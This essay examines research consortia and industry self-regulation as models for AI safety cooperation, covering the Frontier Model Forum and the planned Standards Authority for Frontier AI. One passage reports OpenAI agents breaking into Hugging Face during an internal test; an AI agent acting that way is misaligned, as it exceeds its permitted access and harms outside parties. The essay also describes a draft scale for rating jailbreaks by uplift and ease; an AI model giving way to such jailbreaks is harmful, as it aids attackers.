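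In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) compared many consortia sponsored by the Japanese government to see which kinds work best. They counted the patents that member firms obtained in each consortium's target technologies before, during and after the project. Then they looked at which features went with a larger increase in patents.

Branstetter and Sakakibara found that research consortia did better when their members had more to learn from each other, which they judged by how close the firms' technologies were. Consortia also did better when the research was basic, meaning far from any particular product. They tended to do worse when their members competed directly for customers, though this relationship was weak.

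By these standards, the leading AI developers are only partly suited to joint research. They can learn much from each other because they build similar models in similar ways, but they also sell similar products to the same customers. They can't change either fact, so the main thing they control is what they research together. A general theory of how a weak system can supervise a strong one is a better subject for joint research than a method for making a coding agent more reliable.

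Patents are an imperfect measure for this purpose. AI developers rarely patent safety methods, and a consortium might have produced many patents but few that mattered. The government also chose which projects to sponsor and may have favoured fields that were about to grow anyway, although that would not easily explain why some consortia did better than others.

### Why a regulator mattered

SEMATECH's members worked together because they wanted better products, while companies in the nuclear and chemical industries did so because an accident at one company had damaged its whole industry's reputation.

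In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All of them belong to it and pay for it. Its inspectors, some on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shows them to the members' chief executives, so each knows how the others' plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums.

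Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* how much this peer pressure depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses reactors. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little until the commission ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a report condemning its management, and senior executives left the next year.

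The American chemical industry adopted its own scheme, Responsible Care, in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies in the main trade association promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accidents. In the early years, no outsider checked whether they complied, and the association did not punish those that failed to. Government agencies regulated chemical pollution but did not enforce the codes.

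*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) covers about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. It found that members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation scheme, reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. The companies that joined also tended to be heavier polluters, which suggests that some cared more about improving their reputation than reducing their pollution. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants produced about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the scheme.

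The scheme seems to have done better on accidents. In a companion study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it reduced them by roughly two thirds. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may follow voluntary codes when doing so is in their own interest anyway.

Besides the regulator, the two schemes differed in how many companies they covered and how much those companies competed. There were only a few dozen nuclear companies, and in the 1980s most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a company lost little by showing its faults to the others. AI developers are also few enough to watch each other closely, but they compete much harder than the nuclear companies did. They probably need a regulator more, because peer pressure is weaker when a company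 gains from its peers' mistakes.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) lists safety research, standards and independent evaluation among the forum's first goals.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members fund it and fill its board. Its tasks are to identify good practice and support standards, advance research, and help companies and governments share information. Applicants must show that they take safety seriously and will contribute to joint work. The Forum has no inspectors like those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and nobody can shut down a member that ignores its advice.

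Much of its published work consists of guidance on how to test models and manage their risks. Late in 2026, it released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Security teams already rate ordinary software flaws on a common scale called CVSS, but AI companies each rate jailbreaks in their own way. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Forum's version, which is about cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four points:

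- how much the attacker can do with it that existing tools don't already allow;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easy it is to use;
- how easy it is to find.

The first point counts most and limits the overall rating, which runs from low to critical. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic may score 0 on this point, because criminals can already buy that service cheaply. A jailbreak that lets a model attack computers about as well as it could without safeguards scores 3. The same jailbreak may score lower in two years, because it is always compared with the tools available at the time.

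A common scale would help with the Forum's exchange of threat information, since a developer that received 40 jailbreaks in a week could deal with the critical ones first. Designing the scale was also a modest piece of joint work. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises companies not to rely on it before then.

The Forum's founders and several philanthropists started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million for independent researchers. They chose an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, to administer it, which gave researchers some protection from the companies whose models they might criticise. But the fund is very small. Under SEMATECH's rule of 1 per cent of sales, without the upper limit, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would pay $100 million a year, about ten times the fund's initial total. Britain's Alignment Project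 is also much larger, at £27 million.

In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 reports the view of someone who had worked with the Forum that new bodies of this kind may not solve the problem, and that companies and politicians sometimes create them to answer public worry. The Forum's record gives this view some support. In more than three years, it has produced an information-sharing agreement and a good deal of guidance, but little public evidence of how much safer any model became.

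### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms and is funded by them. As TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes it, developers would give the body up to 30 days before release to test each new advanced model for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. Independent experts would make up most of its board. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, the United States would require every advanced model sold there to pass, whether open or closed and regardless of its country of origin. Start-ups and universities would be exempt.

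Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding for the AI standards body, because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The companies had wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that the three companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Their tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 gives the fullest account of what it would do:

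- support tests by third parties before a model's release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- work out how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members wanted to add to the tests that the US government's CAISI already runs, but nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work. The decision would largely determine the authority's cost, because testing advanced models requires large numbers of chips and people who can draw out a model's full capabilities, rather than the offices and meetings needed to write rules.

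Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models, though the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would define "capable enough", which gives critics such as Aidan Gomez of Cohere more reason to suspect a "cartel". Rivals left out at first would avoid the cost of the tests, but they would have no part in writing the rules with the founders.

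The authority had apparently not opened by early December 2026. A news aggregator's claim that it had already launched is inconsistent with more reliable reports. Huxiu reported in October that it had not. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, still listed a FINRA for AI among ideas that people had suggested. On 4 December, Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reported that the heads of the leading companies agreed on the need for tighter limits but proposed different ways to get them, including laws, common technical measures and an international pact.

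Under an accord with the White House, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Because of the delay, the companies will probably choose their auditors before any common body has set qualifications for auditors. If each auditor uses a different method, nobody will be able to compare their findings.

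#### FINRA without the government

FINRA is a weaker precedent for the new plan than it was for Hassabis's. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that it enforces laws passed by Congress, and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. Brokerage firms cannot ignore it. They also cite Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation and sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with this government backing.

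Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the reported plan does not set out any enforcement powers. In this respect it is closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO. Certified auditors would be a clear improvement on codes that nobody checked, but someone would still need the power to make companies fix the faults that auditors find.

Supporters of voluntary schemes reply that reputation can partly replace a regulator. Hassabis expects developers to want the tests because being tested marks a company as important. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top". He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may well work for practices that candidates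 and customers can see. But companies also joined Responsible Care for their reputation, and many used its name without doing the work it required.

Amodei does not think reputation is enough either. According to Portfolio, he wants legislation because he thinks a single company can undermine a voluntary promise by breaking it.

A review in the 30 days before release comes too late for dangers that arise inside the laboratory, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now appear earlier, during development. It offers the institute's experience to an industry-wide effort on standards but does not seek to impose rules. If the authority opens, it will need rules for how developers test their models as well as for when they may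 sell them.

### How much research a standards body does

Only one of the authority's four reported tasks, the work on tests, clearly needs research. Lawyers and engineers could write rules for reporting incidents or certifying auditors from what they already know. Such rules may be useful, but a body that mostly writes them is coordinating its members rather than doing research.

Setting a technical standard can require a lot of research. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one part of a common scale of model capability. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. This equals 4 bits of information per token, since 2⁴ = 16.

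Models divide text into tokens differently, which makes the raw figures misleading. Suppose one model splits a passage into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, while another splits it into 300 and has a perplexity of 8.

first model: 200 × 4 = 800 bits

second model: 300 × 3 = 900 bits

One model can have a lower perplexity per token than another, which normally means better prediction, but predict the same passage worse because it splits the passage into more tokens and needs more bits in total to encode it. A standards body could fix this by measuring bits per character. It would also have to test whether better prediction goes with the dangerous abilities that the scale is supposed to track. That would take experiments on many models, and developers would have to supply results from models they had not released.

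The best example of a standards body organising research is probably the effort by NIST, the American standards agency, to replace today's encryption before quantum computers can break it. NIST asked for proposals in 2016, then accepted and published 69 from around the world. The researchers spent several years attacking each other's designs. In 2022, two mathematicians broke one of the surviving candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first finished standards in 2024. Portfolio reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five other technology companies have now backed the government's call to adopt such standards quickly.

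NIST defined the problem, gave everyone the same rules and made the final choice, but others invented most of the methods it approved. Rival entrants did much of the checking because each wanted to find the others' mistakes. The planned authority could do something similar with a small research staff. However, it would need to publish the candidates, and it may find it hard to persuade entrants that it will choose fairly, because its founders also sell the products.

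### Which structure suits which problem

The past cases suggest a different arrangement for each of three likely kinds of joint work.

| Joint work | Who should pay | Who should decide | Who may use the results | What happens to a developer that does not contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared verifier | Developers in proportion to revenue, and governments | A board on which developers have no majority | Everyone | It can use the tool but has no say in the design |
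| A test exchange | The members | Neutral staff, with a regulator behind them | Members, and the regulator if a danger is serious | It learns nothing about the others' results |
| A common fund for basic research | Developers, governments and charities | Outside experts | Everyone, unless a result would help attackers | It benefits anyway, unless a law makes it pay |

A shared verifier, whether it checks proofs about software or claims about computing power, is like the machines that SEMATECH's suppliers improved. The partners could hold an open competition, as NIST did, and pay universities or specialist companies to develop the best designs. The developers would then not have to send their best engineers to work beside rivals, and people outside the group could look for hidden flaws. The verifier should be free for outsiders to use, because it becomes more useful as more developers accept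 it. Chipmakers that used SEMATECH's machines without contributing gained at the members' expense, but the partners here would want other developers to install a free device for counting their chips.

Test results are different because members can withhold them, so an exchange can share them only with developers that let it test their models. INPO shows that such an arrangement can work when inspectors visit every member and chief executives see one another's grades. The Forum's current agreement is weaker on this point because it relies on each company to report what it finds. The exchange would also need someone to notify when a member ignores a serious warning. Until Congress creates a regulator that can stop a release, insurers could do part of the job by charging companies with poor results more, although they couldn't stop a release themselves.

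A common fund best suits research that is basic enough to help every developer and far from any developer's product, like that of the more successful Japanese consortia. Such research is also the most prone to free-riding, because developers who pay nothing can still use the published results. In the earlier example, five developers would each gain 3 from a method that costs 10, so the project needed four of them to pay. If a government covered half the cost, two would be enough, each paying 2.5.

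Public money might replace what companies would have spent anyway, as Irwin and Klenow suspected it did in SEMATECH's case. This is less of a concern for research on catastrophic risks, which companies have little reason to fund themselves. A government could also require every large developer by law to pay SEMATECH's 1 per cent fee. It would then not need to persuade developers to join, and it could drop the cap that let the biggest chipmakers pay the smallest share.
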